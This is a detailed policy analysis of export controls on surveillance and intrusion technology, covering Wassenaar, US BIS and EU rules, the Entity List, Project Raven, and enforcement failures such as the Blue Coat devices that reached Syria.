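Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's software. To convince the company, she writes a working attack and emails it to the company's engineers. Her email arguably contains technology for developing intrusion software, so she would have to wait for a licence, and criminals could find the same flaw in the meantime. Companies that test their clients' defences had a similar problem, because they break into clients' networks on request using tools that work much like a spyware console.

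The 2015 text was also loosely worded. It covered software for "communication with" intrusion software, which might well include tools for studying malware. Even an automatic updater delivers code that changes how someone else's computer runs.

The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated the entry with the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the three main changes the members published in December 2017. The new text refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, which fits malicious tools more closely. It exempts technical knowledge that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. It also exempts products that only provide basic updates, if the owner or administrator of the machine authorises them.

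The researchers were largely right about the original text, but their successful opposition delayed the internet surveillance control because BIS had put both controls in the same proposal. The surveillance control drew far fewer comments, yet American exporters did not have to comply with it until March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar members agreed on it.

### The American rules of 2020 and 2021

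On 6 October 2020, BIS changed how it judges export licence applications. *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review*, a note from the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that the rule looked like an update on crime-control items but affected nearly every kind of licence. Officials now ask whether the buyer could use an item "specifically to violate or abuse human rights", whatever the reason for listing it. The only exception is for items controlled because of short supply at home.

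But the rule created no new licence requirements, so officials still never see orders for databases that don't need a licence. Congress had given BIS room to go further. The law-journal article *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) quotes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which defines dual-use items to include those with "law-enforcement-related applications", but BIS's own explanation of "dual-use" leaves out policing.

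The rule of October 2021 put the revised Wassenaar entries on the Commerce Control List, for reasons of national security and anti-terrorism. It also created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets companies send these "cybersecurity items" to most countries without an individual licence. An exporter cannot use ACE in four situations:

- The destination is under an embargo, as Iran and Cuba are.
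- The buyer is a government body, or someone acting for one, from a country in Group D. The group covers countries that worry Washington because of national security, weapons proliferation or an arms embargo.
- The buyer is private but located in a Group D country listed for national security or an arms embargo. There are exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries can also receive the hacking-related items, though not the internet surveillance systems.
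- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on an information system without the permission of its owner, operator or administrator.

Some friendly Group D countries, such as Israel and Taiwan, get limited relief from the ban on government buyers. Eligibility for licence exceptions is a political choice and can change, as it recently did for the UAE.

The condition about permission is a good safeguard against spyware, because the owner of a hacked phone never agrees to the hacking. It does almost nothing to control a national monitoring system like Area's in Syria, where the customer owned the network. Control of such a system depends entirely on the restriction on government buyers.

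One company asked BIS to drop or change the rule on people acting for governments, complaining that researchers would have to check whether foreign colleagues worked for a government before talking to them. BIS refused because a government could otherwise get the tools through a contractor, according to its final rule in the Federal Register (2022). The final rule also closed a loophole by adding ACE's condition about permission to ENC, a more generous exception under which most encryption items can be exported. A hacking tool with encryption features can count as an encryption item, so an exporter could otherwise have avoided the condition by adding encryption to the tool.

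These controls affect very little trade. In 2020 American companies made 980 shipments, worth $39 million, under the codes that the rule amended. BIS counted 120 of them that would now need a licence and estimated about 50 more under the new codes, or 170 applications a year. It put the paperwork for these at 84 hours and $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, which is probably fair, since the figure leaves out the time companies spend working out whether the rule applies to them. But nobody offered a better number, and BIS expects the internet surveillance entry to cover few products.

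### The European Union's catch-all

The EU's control list includes the 2013 Wassenaar entries and several related ones, among them equipment that intercepts mobile phone signals over the air and some forensic tools for getting into locked devices. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 added a catch-all control covering goods used for repression, which can require a licence for unlisted goods. The EU already had catch-alls for weapons of mass destruction and for military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Article 5 is one of the few export rules aimed directly at misuse by the buyer.

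The article applies only to "cyber-surveillance items". Under the regulation's definition, these are dual-use products that their makers "specially designed" for "covert surveillance" of people, and that do this by watching, copying or examining the data in computer systems or phone networks.

Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence if a national authority tells it that the buyer may intend an item for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that becomes aware of such an intention must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

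Exporters were unsure what Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation meant, and the EU did not publish guidelines until October 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret "specially designed" to mean that the product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, although it may have other uses. "Aware" means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so the possibility of misuse does not by itself trigger the duty to notify authorities. Exporters must still take steps to assess the risk, so they cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to find out.

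Those steps are fairly demanding on paper. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Issues New Export Due Diligence Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Tech* (2024) reports that companies should screen every end user and consignee and assess the risks of each transaction in detail. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, a summary by Helder, Klaui and colleagues (2024) at the law firm Akin, adds that companies should plan how to reduce any harm they foresee, and lists marketing that stresses covert capabilities among the warning signs. The advertising of sellers in China showed that this is a sensible sign to look for.

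"Covert" is harder to apply. The Council treats surveillance as covert when people cannot objectively expect it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in an October 2024 analysis that facial recognition might therefore fall outside the definition when it uses street cameras everyone can see. However, the Council accepts that filming in public can be covert if the authorities use the footage for a purpose people don't know about. Even so, much repression is open, like the door-to-door collection of face scans in Xinjiang. The software that secretly combined those scans with other data would fit the definition better.

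SIPRI reported that the catch-all had seen only limited use by October 2024 and thought one likely reason was that exporters did not know how to apply it. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the guidelines contain no case studies. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE supported voluntary guidance in its *Recommendations in Response to EU Commission's Public Consultation Guidelines* (2023), but warned that it should not interfere with an exporter's own timely decision about licensing. The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate the catch-all after 10 September 2024.

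### Four products for one police ministry

Suppose the interior ministry that ordered the 400 servers now wants to monitor all of the country's internet traffic. The country is in Group D and under no embargo. The ministry orders a carrier router, a commercial database, a purpose-built interception system and a batch of advanced AI chips. The table compares the results of the different tests.

| Product | US crime-control list | 2013 internet surveillance test | EU cyber-surveillance definition | Other grounds for a US licence |
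|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier router | Passes | Passes, because it forwards traffic without indexing or searching it | Passes, because its main purpose is to run a network | Encryption, though an exception covers most items |
| Commercial database | Passes | Passes, because it does not analyse network traffic | Passes, because it is for storing any kind of record | Usually none, apart from encryption |
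| Interception system | Passes, because the list does not name it | Caught, if it meets all six conditions | Caught, either on the EU list or through Article 5 | Secret listening, if its design is primarily useful for that |
| Advanced AI chip | Passes | Passes | Passes, because it can do any kind of calculation | Computing performance |

The surveillance controls do not cover the router, even if it includes lawful interception, because BIS does not treat civil network equipment as a surveillance system. The router may still need a licence because it encrypts traffic and the buyer is a police ministry, and the encryption rules are stricter for some government customers. If it does, the human rights review introduced in 2020 would apply. The ministry's record would then be reviewed only because the router has a feature that protects people's privacy.

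Deep packet inspection equipment is a less clear case. On its own, it might read and extract messages without indexing them or mapping relationships, so the 2013 control would not cover it. SIPRI thinks the EU guidelines could cover such a component if its makers designed it for covert surveillance, even if they sold it as a civilian product.

The database is the clearest case of a general-purpose good that escapes these controls. A European seller who knows for certain that the ministry will use it to keep files on demonstrators is "aware" in every ordinary sense, but Article 5 still imposes no duty to notify anyone, because that duty applies only to cyber-surveillance items and a commercial database is not one.

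The result could be different for a contractor who sells the finished system. According to the Council, cameras that only watch the public are not cyber-surveillance items, but a system that combines them with AI or large-scale data analysis might be. This reasonably puts more of the burden on contractors and on companies that help design a policing system, as the Huadi blueprints describe IBM doing.

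The rules work best on the interception system. An American exporter could not use ACE because the customer is a government body in Group D, and a European exporter would need a licence because the system is on the EU list. If the maker removed the relationship-mapping feature to escape the 2013 entry, Article 5 could still apply in Europe if the exporter knew about the intended use or the authority had warned the exporter about it. American exporters would still have to consider the stricter control on secret listening, which takes precedence when an item fits both that control and the 2013 entry.

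AI chips are as general-purpose as databases, yet the United States requires a licence to export the most powerful ones in many cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its October 2022 controls on advanced computing were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. But the list covers chips according to their performance, regardless of what they calculate. The basic graphics card in the Zhongshan police specification would be far below the limit, while a chip for medical research could exceed it.

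### Why the lists stay narrow

Governments have a good reason to write narrow descriptions. SIPRI distinguishes "single-use" tools, which companies make specifically for police and intelligence agencies, from "truly dual-use" ones. The EU's list contains only single-use tools because states feared that controls on dual-use tools would disrupt trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. The argument over intrusion software shows that this fear was realistic.

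Cremean also argues that excessive controls can cost American companies foreign revenue, damage relations with allies and weaken the country's position in the market, so any future AI controls should be limited in scope. The volume of trade supports the general point, since American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services were worth about $55.7 billion in 2019. Adding "databases" or "network equipment" to the control list would require a licensing office that expected 170 extra applications a year to review sales across a large part of the industry, and nearly all the sales it delayed would be harmless.

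Narrow lists also go out of date, and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have trouble agreeing on updates. Switzerland has proposed a control on services that exploit phone networks to locate people, but SIPRI expected political divisions in the group to block it for now. Germany and Spain have instead used their national lists to control systems that store intercepted data. In July 2024, the United States proposed a control on facial recognition. A country can update its own list faster, but buyers can still order from exporters in other countries.

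None of these additions to the control lists would have done much to restrict the databases in Xinjiang. An entry broad enough to cover the police software used there would also cover the software in most hospitals and banks.

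## Export controls on buyers and on services

A control based on the customer can treat a hospital's database differently from a police database without describing the software. But the customer is hard to define, because a government has many departments and a company can set up many subsidiaries.

### The 1978 ban on sales to South Africa's police

On 16 February 1978 the Carter administration banned exports of American goods and unpublished technical data to the police and military of South Africa and of Namibia, which South Africa then ruled. The Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (1978) that the ban was meant to support human rights and to strengthen American compliance with United Nations resolutions on arms for South Africa.

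The ban on exports to the South African police covered every kind of product, including spare parts, so no official had to decide whether a computer counted as surveillance equipment. An exporter broke the rules if it knew, or had reason to know, that the goods would reach the police "directly or indirectly". Foreign distributors with bulk licences had to certify that they would not sell to the police, and every invoice for goods going to South Africa had to carry a notice forbidding such sales.

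Commerce Secretary Juanita Kreps had wanted an exception for servicing equipment that the police and military already owned. She argued that American companies' reputation for reliability depended on it, and that the government had allowed such servicing after the UN's 1963 arms embargo. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski (1978) gave her two months for existing contracts. The manager of IBM's South African subsidiary then told a British magazine that IBM would service police and military computers as long as it had parts. In *Computing Apartheid*, a briefing for church investors, Leonard (1978) pointed out that this might break the new rule.

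A bigger problem was that most of the offices that ran apartheid were not part of the police. The ban did not apply to the population register, which ran on IBM machines but belonged to the Interior Department, or to the boards that issued permits to black South Africans. *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains* (Conrad, 1982) found that the great majority of government departments were exempt. The State Tender Board, a central purchasing agency, also bought for several departments, including the military, and could conceal which of them would get a machine.

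The ban applied to American goods, but American companies also made goods elsewhere. An industry analyst told Conrad that over 70% of the computer equipment American multinationals sold in South Africa came from their factories outside the United States. In 1979 a US embassy official reported to Washington that most American firms had kept selling by switching to foreign components. Some American goods also got through. In 1978 the South African police received a system assembled by the British firm ICL that contained nine disc storage units made by the American company Control Data. Control Data denied responsibility, and the Commerce Department investigated.

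The police could also use other departments' computers, since eight government agencies had already agreed to process work for any department. The head of computing at the Anglo-American Corporation told a Johannesburg newspaper that the US authorities could not stop the police from sharing spare capacity. Cloud computing later created the same problem on a larger scale. BIS treated cloud computing as outside export controls from 2009 until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

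IBM's chairman, Frank Cary, told shareholders in 1977 that "we do not and cannot control the actions of our customers". Leonard replied that a supplier could still cut off spare parts, maintenance and further business. Without parts and maintenance, a customer's machines would be hard to keep running.

The Reagan administration loosened the ban on 1 March 1982. Companies could now generally sell to the police personal computers and communications equipment that would not "contribute significantly" to police functions. Foreign systems sold to the police could also contain up to 20% American components. A licensing official acknowledged that the Commerce Department had no criteria for deciding what was significant.

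The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Exports to South Africa* (1982) supported the change on practical grounds. It called the old rules unenforceable because no embassy official could recognise an American part in a West German light aircraft, and noted that South Africa got only 16.5% of its imports from the United States. The Foundation also wanted to offer Pretoria something during talks on Namibian independence. In Congress, Crockett (1982) complained that the new rules had "effectively dismantled" the policy. Conrad's evidence supports the Heritage Foundation on enforcement, but it equally supports extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries.

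Congress tightened the restrictions on computer sales to South Africa again in 1986. The controls on exports to the police ended on 25 May 1994, fifteen days after the country's first government elected by voters of all races took office (Bureau of Export Administration, *Exports to South Africa; Removal of Foreign Policy Controls*, 1994).

### How the Entity List works

Unlike the 1978 ban, which covered a category of customers, the Entity List covers customers that officials name individually. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. It can list organisations that are acting, or are at significant risk of acting, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Those interests include human rights, and by July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024)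 had listed 103 organisations on that ground.

Most listings require a licence for everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, and rule out licence exceptions. A listing can therefore stop the sale of an ordinary database, which the product lists cannot do. It does not cover foreign goods outside the EAR or stop the listed organisation from selling its own products.

A listed organisation can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to remove it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the paperwork takes 15 hours, but getting an answer can take much longer. The export lawyer Doug Jacobson told The Wire China that a Singaporean client had been "in limbo".

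In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations over the repression in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies (the regional police, 18 city and county bureaus and a police college). The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

After the listing, American companies could no longer sell openly to the Xinjiang police, although American processors still turned up in Chinese-made servers there. The surveillance companies lost access to American parts but kept the Chinese state as a customer, and Hikvision's revenue grew in both 2020 and 2021. The listing named no police outside Xinjiang, so it did not affect the systems that track petitioners in Jiangsu.

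### Sandvine

Sandvine, a Canadian company with an American private equity owner, makes deep packet inspection equipment that internet providers use to manage traffic. In 2018 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked its devices to the delivery of government spyware in Turkey. In 2023 they examined an attack on Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian opposition politician who had announced a run for president. They found that when he visited unencrypted websites, a Sandvine device on the Egyptian network silently redirected his phone to a page that tried to install spyware.

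BIS added Sandvine to the Entity List in February 2024 for supplying Egypt with technology used in mass web monitoring and censorship. In September the company said it would do business only in democracies. It said it had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more, including Egypt. BIS removed it from the list in October.

A listing was an unusually strong threat to Sandvine. As a maker of network equipment, it depended on American chips and software, and its customers in democracies had reason to worry that it might not be able to deliver. Those customers were worth much more to it than Egypt was. Hikvision could wait out a listing because it had an enormous home market.

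The effect on people in Egypt is harder to tell. When a supplier leaves, its devices lose updates and repairs but may stay in use. Egypt could also buy a replacement from a company that depends less on the United States, and Chinese firms sell similar equipment.

### The affiliates rule

BIS used to apply a listing only to the legal entity it named, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could buy American goods unless BIS listed it too. BIS listed five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang in March 2023, more than three years after it listed their parent.

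The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, closed this gap. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), it covered foreign companies in which one or more listed parties together owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If one listed company held 30% of a supplier and another held 25%, exports to the supplier would need licences as if BIS had listed it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) notes that the Treasury already used the same threshold for financial sanctions. The Wire China estimated that the rule added more than 20,000 companies.

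The rule lasted six weeks. China reacted angrily, and on 1 November the Trump administration announced a trade deal in which it promised to suspend the rule, according to International Trade Insights (2025). In return, China suspended the broad controls it had announced in October on rare earth minerals, which American factories depend on.

In *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, Democratic senators objected that blacklisted companies could again buy advanced American technology and that the unstable rules made it harder for honest companies to do business. They were right about the loophole, but went too far in claiming that the deal had suspended BIS's ability to enforce controls on AI chips, because the existing listings and the licence requirements for those chips remained in force.

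The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 without considering the public comments it had received on the rule. China likewise extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported, and its suspension of separate measures against 11 others. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) traces the Chinese decision to trade talks in New York and Washington in September 2026.

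The Biden administration had already traded away this kind of control in November 2023, when it took the Chinese police ministry's forensic science institute off the Entity List to get China's help against fentanyl. The institute had been listed since 2020 over Xinjiang. Both decisions may have been reasonable bargains. But a company deciding whether to drop a Chinese customer has to consider that the rule against selling to it may be lifted within weeks.

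### Project Raven

None of these controls would stop an American from going abroad to carry out the surveillance. In 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, a secret hacking operation for the UAE that had recruited more than a dozen former US intelligence staff. Its targets included activists, journalists, foreign governments and American citizens, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy agencies*.

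The Americans first worked for CyberPoint, a Maryland contractor with US government permission to help the UAE. The UAE later moved the work to a local company, DarkMatter, and some of the staff moved with it. US prosecutors said three of them were told several times that this work needed a State Department licence, and carried on without one. Their team developed tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, told Reuters she lost confidence in the project when she found it was spying on Americans.

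In September 2021 the three men, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, entered deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors drop the charges without a trial if the defendants meet certain conditions for a set period. The men agreed to pay a combined $1.68 million and to accept limits on their future work.

The prosecutors relied on hacking law and on arms export rules, which treat some technical help to foreign governments as a "defence service". Both fit people who built tools for breaking into phones, but much less well an American who trains a foreign agency's analysts or maintains its database, because the agency may own the system and the system may contain no weapons.

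### From military intelligence to the police

The legal basis for restricting Americans' services grew slowly. A 1994 presidential order told BIS to continue regulating Americans' help with weapons of mass destruction, even when no American product was involved. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 extended this authority to help for "foreign military intelligence services". BIS implemented the change in January 2021 with a rule covering services and goods for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries.

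The word "military" left out most of the agencies that watch dissidents, such as China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian body. In December 2022 Congress amended the act to cover "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", using language that began as an amendment by Democratic Senator Ron Wyden. The change authorized BIS to write a rule but did not itself forbid anything.

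The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two proposals on 25 July 2024. The table draws on their texts and on the summary in BIS's *Commerce Proposes Restrictions on U.S. Persons’ Support* (2024).

| Customer | Countries | Goods that would need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces and national guards | Those under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Everything subject to the EAR |
| Intelligence agencies, civilian or military | More than 40 | Everything subject to the EAR |
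| Contractors that support the military | Those under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Everything on the Commerce Control List |
| "Foreign-security end users", such as police | Those under a US arms embargo, and a few under wider sanctions | Everything on the Commerce Control List |

BIS defined foreign-security end users broadly, as bodies with the authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force". The definition covers every level from the national ministry to the town police, and outside bodies that do the same work, which may include data centres, forensic laboratories and labour camps. It excludes fire and ambulance services. The broad definition avoids the main weakness of the 1978 ban, because a population office that monitors people would probably qualify even without uniformed staff.

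The rule would also have affected ordinary products. The Commerce Control List includes many common servers and programs with encryption that normally go to China without a licence. Under the proposal, these products would need one if the exporter knew the buyer was a police bureau, and BIS would generally refuse it if it saw an unacceptable risk of human rights abuses. Yet BIS expected fewer than 200 applications. Perhaps few American companies still sell directly to such customers, or BIS may have underestimated how many ordinary goods the rule would cover.

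The part on services was much narrower. Americans would need permission to support a police body only if BIS had named that body on the Entity List with a special footnote. An American engineer could keep maintaining a Chinese police bureau's database until BIS listed the bureau this way.

The rule also applied to a narrow set of countries. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not under an American arms embargo, so it would not have covered sales to their police. The longer list for intelligence agencies would probably have included the UAE, which was then in Country Group D, so the rule might have covered an operation like Project Raven.

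BIS also proposed adding facial recognition systems to the crime-control items. It explained that it meant systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the draft entry reads only "facial recognition systems". The entry exempts software that only detects a face or checks that a person may unlock a phone or enter a building. An app that sorts holiday photos by person fits neither exemption, so it could arguably have needed a licence for export to many countries.

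Companies had given BIS some reason to prefer controls on buyers. When it asked in 2020 about new controls on surveillance technology, 11 of the 22 comments it received supported rules based on the end user or end use instead of product lists. Some commenters feared that a product list would also cover harmless uses, such as cars that recognise their drivers.

### Why the 2022 law still has little effect

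BIS has not finished either rule. On 25 August 2026, a bipartisan group of three senators and three House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, urging him to do so (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). According to the letter, many countries' spy agencies may legally employ consultants based in the United States and buy American surveillance, hacking and AI tools. A company may even sell uncontrolled commercial goods to a Chinese intelligence agency when it knows the agency will use them to spy on American companies.

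The 2021 rule already restricts support for military intelligence, so the lawmakers overstated one point when they wrote that American companies can still legally support military, security and intelligence bodies in China. Their complaint is accurate for civilian agencies and most police. They also asked for stronger terms than BIS had proposed, including a wider range of countries.

The letter blames administrations of both parties. The Biden administration had less than four months left when the comment period ended. The Trump administration projected an interim final rule for July 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW, but none had appeared by early December.

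BIS was able to write difficult rules in that time. In November it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a far more complicated measure aimed at Chinese companies that rent AI chips abroad. The trade truce may partly explain the delay in the rule on police and intelligence agencies, since China would certainly object to a rule that treats its whole police force as a likely abuser. This is a guess, and the lawmakers did not suggest it.

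## How export controls are enforced and where enforcement fails

In October 2011 a group of hackers called Telecomix published about 54 gigabytes of records from machines that filtered the internet in Syria. The records showed which web pages Syrians had tried to open and whether the machines had blocked each one. Blue Coat Systems, a California company, had made the machines, and Syria was under an American embargo.

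Within weeks Blue Coat confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* that at least 13 of its devices were in Syria, and said it had shipped them to a distributor in Dubai, believing they were for a ministry in Iraq. In April 2013 the distributor, Computerlinks FZCO, agreed to pay a $2.8 million penalty for three transactions between October 2010 and May 2011, worth about $1.4 million. According to BIS, Computerlinks knew the goods were going to Syria but told Blue Coat that the customers were Iraq's telecommunications ministry and an Afghan internet provider. BIS, which had already put a man and a company in the UAE on the Entity List over the shipments, did not charge Blue Coat.

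### Who can notice a breach

Blue Coat's only information about the customers came from its distributor. BIS's guidance let the company rely on that information, because an order for web filters from a ministry in Baghdad is not unusual.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can send someone to visit a buyer before granting a licence, but rarely does. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 54 of these pre-licence checks in the 2025 fiscal year and about 30,500 licence applications processed in the 2025 calendar year. That is roughly one check for every 560 applications.

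Once goods are on their way, BIS analysts can find them in shipping records. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with Russia and Belarus, reports that analysts searched millions of lines of data largely by hand, in spreadsheets. One looked for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or did not use BIS's own guide to choosing targets.

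After delivery, BIS can carry out a post-shipment verification. An analyst picks a shipment and notifies the foreign government or the company of the check. An export control officer then visits the site, looks for the goods and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules, "unfavourable" means something is wrong, and "unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because nobody would let them in. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. After a bad result, the analyst should put the buyer on a watch list. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation.

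An inspection of the Iraqi ministry would probably have exposed the Blue Coat diversion in an afternoon, because the devices weren't there. Inspections work much less well when the buyer is a police force, because the inspector has to ask the police's own government for access, and the police have time to prepare.

The table shows who is in a position to notice each kind of breach.

| Stage | Who could notice | Signs of diversion | Signs of misuse by the buyer |
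|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Exporter | An order that doesn't fit the customer | The customer's public record |
| Licence application | BIS and other departments | A buyer that doesn't exist | The country's human rights record |
| Shipment | Customs officers and BIS analysts | An odd route or a false label | None |
| After delivery | Export control officer | Missing goods | Few, unless the officer asks what the machines are doing |
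| Operation | Manufacturer, through updates and support | Contact from the wrong country | Sometimes, in requests for help |
| Any time | Researchers, leakers and victims | Traces on the public internet | Leaked files and accounts of interrogations |

Blue Coat was better placed than BIS to detect its devices in Syria, because they sent automatic status messages to the company's own servers, and an internet address usually reveals which country a message comes from. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that it did not monitor where the messages came from. It had no legal duty to do so and probably no commercial reason either.

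Outsiders could also find exported devices without anyone's permission. In January 2013, Citizen Lab reported that it had scanned the internet for the characteristic replies of Blue Coat equipment and found the company's filters in countries including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. No embargo prevented Blue Coat from selling to those three countries, so an export control officer who found the same devices would have had no violation to report.

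### Officers and checks

In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad. Congress.wiki (2025), summarising a bill to post at least 20, gives 11, and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 that June. By July 2026 there were 25, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the prepared testimony of BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, who wants 65. His term, "enforcement officials stationed overseas", could cover a slightly wider group, though the law-firm commentary in Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* treats them as export control officers.

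BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, and officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them. If there were 12 officers, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week, while also traveling between countries. That leaves little time to find out how a police force uses its servers.

China has the largest gap between shipments and checks. From the 2020 to the 2024 fiscal year, American companies made about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong, and BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications, or about one for every 14,600 exports. Most exports are harmless and analysts target the risky ones, so this ratio overstates the problem. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) also found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's records. Nobody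 had carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. Analysts had not filed the results of the other 76 for closure on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year.

In 13 cases the analysts failed to add Chinese parties with bad results to the watch list, so later licence applications from those parties might not have received extra scrutiny. BIS managers learned about the backlog only from the auditors. A supervisor partly blamed the case-tracking software, which cannot send reminders. BIS agreed with both of the auditors' recommendations and either added the missing names or opened investigations.

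### Staff and the July letters

Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bureau's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thinks the problem is poor management as well as a lack of money. In a letter dated 29 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she wrote that the whole Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff, and she asked BIS how many of its own people had left. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) mentions "significant personnel turnover" at BIS. Warren also complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023, and that the average licence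 took 62 days, up from 38 in 2023. Her complaint about licences is weaker, since the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the current leadership arrived.

Warren asked for answers by 12 August, but BIS does not appear to have published any. An earlier letter was about foreign chip factories. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) quotes her fear that companies like Huawei could again obtain millions of advanced chips through these factories. BIS partly addressed that letter in November with a rule that gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show that their chips fall outside the controls.

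### What a penalty costs

BIS imposed or helped obtain $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The totals depend heavily on a few cases. A $95 million settlement with the design-software company Cadence made up most of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. The big cases concern supplying Chinese chipmakers and weapons programmes, and none of those Kessler listed is about repression.

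His head of enforcement, David Peters, thinks the fines are still too low. He told Congress that the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Computerlinks paid about twice the value of its sales. If a company makes a 20% profit on a forbidden sale, a fine of twice the price is ten times the profit, so in purely financial terms the sale is worth making if the company thinks its chance of being caught is below one in ten. Given the number of checks, many sellers could reasonably believe that. Individuals also have to consider the risk of prison, and BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions of people and companies in the 2025 fiscal year.

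Higher fines do little to improve compliance at a company that doesn't understand the rules. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that government training and outreach slowed while penalties rose. BIS says its advisers answered 35,516 calls and emails in the 2025 fiscal year, 4,755 more than the year before. Outreach could have slowed even as inquiries rose, since companies ask more questions when rules are confusing.

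### Resellers

A reseller can defeat an export control simply by giving a false name for the customer, as Computerlinks did. The manufacturer's paperwork was then in order. The method still works for far more valuable goods. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The case has not yet been tried.

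Chinese buyers routinely get around export controls. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, describes restricted chips reaching China through opaque vendors and resale by companies from third countries. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and corporate records to map surveillance suppliers in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and concludes that the procurement networks were designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls.

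A manufacturer could require its distributors to report every final customer, and BIS could audit the reports. Distributors often resist because the manufacturer could use this information to sell to their customers directly. Reporting would be expensive for ordinary servers, which change hands many times, and its accuracy would still depend on the distributor's honesty.

### Updates and repairs

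A diverted device is much less useful without updates, such as current website lists for a web filter or security fixes for a server. After its devices were discovered in Syria, Blue Coat said it had no way to switch them off remotely. The strongest step it could take was to cut them off from its update services.

An American rule called General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from servicing an item they know was exported illegally, but a company that does not check where its update requests come from will seldom know. The rule also does not apply to goods that reached the police legally, as much of the older American equipment in Chinese police departments did.

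Withdrawing support also harms people who have done nothing wrong. If a manufacturer stops sending security fixes to a whole country, hospitals and newspapers there become easier to hack, including by their own government. Cutting off only the machines the police use avoids this, but the manufacturer has to know which ones they are.

### Subsidiaries outside China

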